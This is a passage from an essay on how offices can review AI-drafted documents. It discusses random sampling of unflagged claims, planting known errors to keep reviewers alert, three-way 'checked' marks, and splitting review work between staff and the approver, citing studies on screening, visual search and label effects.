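At ten minutes per claim, 20 checks take more than three hours and 100 take nearly 17. Choosing the claims more cleverly can't avoid most of this work. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that halving the number of missed errors an office wants to rule out roughly doubles the checking required, even with the best possible method.

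Lawyers have argued for years about whether such samples are worth the trouble. In eDiscovery, the search of electronic documents for evidence, some early reviews sampled the unreviewed pile to estimate what share of it was relevant. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes the field's fixation on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of two percentage points. In a pile of 100,000 documents, two points is 2,000 documents, which could be as many as the search had found. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects that even samples of this size give only a coarse estimate of recall, and that they may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success.

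That objection is right about a single draft. If 10 of the 200 unflagged claims were wrong, a sample of 20 would miss all of them about a third of the time, though it would almost certainly catch at least one error if 50 were wrong. An office can also learn more by pooling results from similar drafts. If it checks 20 unflagged claims in each of ten drafts and finds no errors, the rule of three puts the average error rate in unflagged text at 1.5 per cent or less. This helps the office decide whether to keep the tool, although any one draft could be much worse than average.

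Random checks of claims will also miss omissions, such as a licensing scheme's lack of an appeal.

### Planted errors

Airports use planted threats to keep security screeners alert. Software adds images of guns, knives or bombs to X-rays of real bags and tells screeners when they have spotted one. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), many countries require this system, which also identifies screeners who miss too many threats. An office could similarly plant known errors in unflagged text and tell reviewers that some of the text contains them.

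The method addresses people's tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Good flags could make this problem worse. If a tool flags most of a draft's errors, the reviewer may read many pages of unflagged text without finding an error, and so become less likely to notice the few that remain.

Becker and colleagues tested planted targets on students searching for a letter T among Ls. In the first experiment, with 102 students, only one ordinary display in ten contained a T. Adding 50 displays with a planted T, and showing students afterwards where it was, significantly improved their performance on the ordinary displays, and false alarms remained rare. In a later experiment with 32 students and two target letters, planting targets raised detection from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent.

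The improvement depended on which targets the researchers planted. When students searched for two letters but every planted target was the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking suggested this was because students looked earlier at items that resembled the letter planted most often, without inspecting more items in total.

If reviewers behave the same way, planting false citations will make them better at finding false citations but may not help them find faulty inferences. An office would need to plant every kind of error it wants reviewers to find, including altered words and missing provisions. Even a small share of each kind may help, since students improved slightly on a letter that made up only a fifth of the planted targets.

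Planted errors can also measure how often reviewers catch unflagged errors, which is the most obvious number missing from the break-even calculation. If a reviewer finds 6 of 20 planted errors, the measured detection rate is 30 per cent, but with so few errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 54 per cent. Planting the same errors in drafts without flags would show whether flags lower the detection rate. The experiments on business summaries and machine translations used planted errors to measure reviewers' performance, but did not test whether planting errors regularly keeps reviewers alert.

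A planted error could end up in an official text. A fake gun exists only in an image on a screener's monitor, but a false sentence can be copied into an email, quoted in another document or approved. Keeping a list of the planted errors and deleting them at the end is not enough, because a reviewer might change a true sentence to agree with a planted one, and that change would remain.

It is safer to plant errors only in copies of old drafts that nobody can approve, and to mix those copies into reviewers' ordinary work. The first experiment by Becker and colleagues gives this some support, because a separate block of test displays worked about as well as displays scattered through the task. The drawback is that reviewers spend time on documents nobody needs. If an office plants errors in live drafts, its software should compare the final text with the original and block publication until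 a person has cleared every planted passage and any edits that followed from it.

Reviewers could also learn to recognise artificial errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that some projected images look unrealistic, which could make the airport system less effective. An office can reduce this problem by reusing real errors that its reviewers missed.

### Three marks in place of two

A draft can mark each passage as checked and supported, checked and doubtful, or not checked, so that an unflagged passage no longer seems to have passed a check.

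The best evidence comes from research on news headlines. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing on social media. One group saw no labels. Another saw "FALSE" stamped on three-quarters of the false headlines, and a third group also saw "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true ones. The researchers told each group what a missing label meant.

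| | No labels | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would share an unlabelled false headline | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| Thought unlabelled headlines had been verified | – | 38.3% | 16.0% |

The "TRUE" labels removed the extra trust in unlabelled false headlines, but they also made people less willing to share unlabelled true ones, and the rate fell from about 41 to 35 per cent. For a reviewer, the equivalent would be extra checks on correct text, which take time but seldom do harm.

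"Checked" labels seem to make people less wary of the text that carries them. People were willing to share 46.0 per cent of the true headlines labelled "TRUE", compared with 40.9 per cent when no headlines had labels. But unlabelled headlines got about the same increase when only false ones had labels. The "TRUE" labels therefore seem to have moved the extra trust from headlines that might not have been checked to headlines that had been.

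That is a good trade if the checks are accurate. Pennycook and colleagues used only accurate checks, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when a "TRUE" label is wrong. Suppose the tool marks 140 claims in a draft as supported and 4 of them are wrong. A reviewer who skips all 140 will miss all 4 errors, while one who finds half the errors in a draft without flags would miss 2. Random checks should therefore include a separate sample of "supported" claims, so that the office learns how often the mark is wrong.

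Marking every supported claim also adds clutter. Leaving one of the three kinds of text plain can reduce this, and it should be the unchecked text. The van-traffic inference would then stay plain, and the reviewer would know they had to judge it themselves. If the tool crashed or skipped a table, the affected part of the draft would correctly look unchecked, whereas it would look checked if plain text meant "checked".

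### Dividing the work between staff and the approver

Under this arrangement, staff read the whole draft and settle questions about facts and sources, while the approver decides on the passages flagged as novel. In the drone briefing, a member of staff would look for the noise survey, and the approver would decide whether operators should lose their licences without an appeal. Because staff check details such as page numbers, the approver has more time for decisions that only the approver can make.

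*The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, a study from a British lung-screening trial, offers a loose comparison. Radiologists read chest scans with marks made by radiographers, the staff trained to take medical images. All but the most sensitive radiologist found more nodules, and average reading time fell, but false alarms increased. Because the radiologists still examined the scans themselves, the study supports having staff prepare the draft more than having an approver read only the flagged parts.

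Staff could also put their own opinion beside each flag, but this might make the approver too doubtful. In three experiments, *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found that always showing a second opinion beside an AI's recommendation made people rely less on the AI whether it was wrong or right. When people could choose when to ask for another person's opinion, they sometimes relied less on wrong recommendations without becoming too sceptical of right ones. An approver might therefore do better to read the clause first and open the staff's note only when the decision is difficult.

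A full reading by staff uses up some of the time that AI drafting was supposed to save. Having the approver read everything as well takes even more time, and the benefit is uncertain. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which having two people search reduced misses of rare targets, and another in which it didn't.

The most serious objection is that the approver may never see a novelty the tool missed. The tool would not flag, for example, the three ordinary provisions that together let one official close down a drone operator. Staff might also read less carefully because they expect the approver to catch any problems, while the approver assumes that staff already have.

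To reduce this risk, staff can add to the tool's list any novelties they find and a short description of what each part of the draft allows officials to do. The approver can then read one randomly chosen section in full. If it contains an unlisted novelty, the approver has reason to distrust the list and read the rest of the draft. In a small office where one person does both jobs, that person can check the facts in one sitting and make the policy decisions in another.
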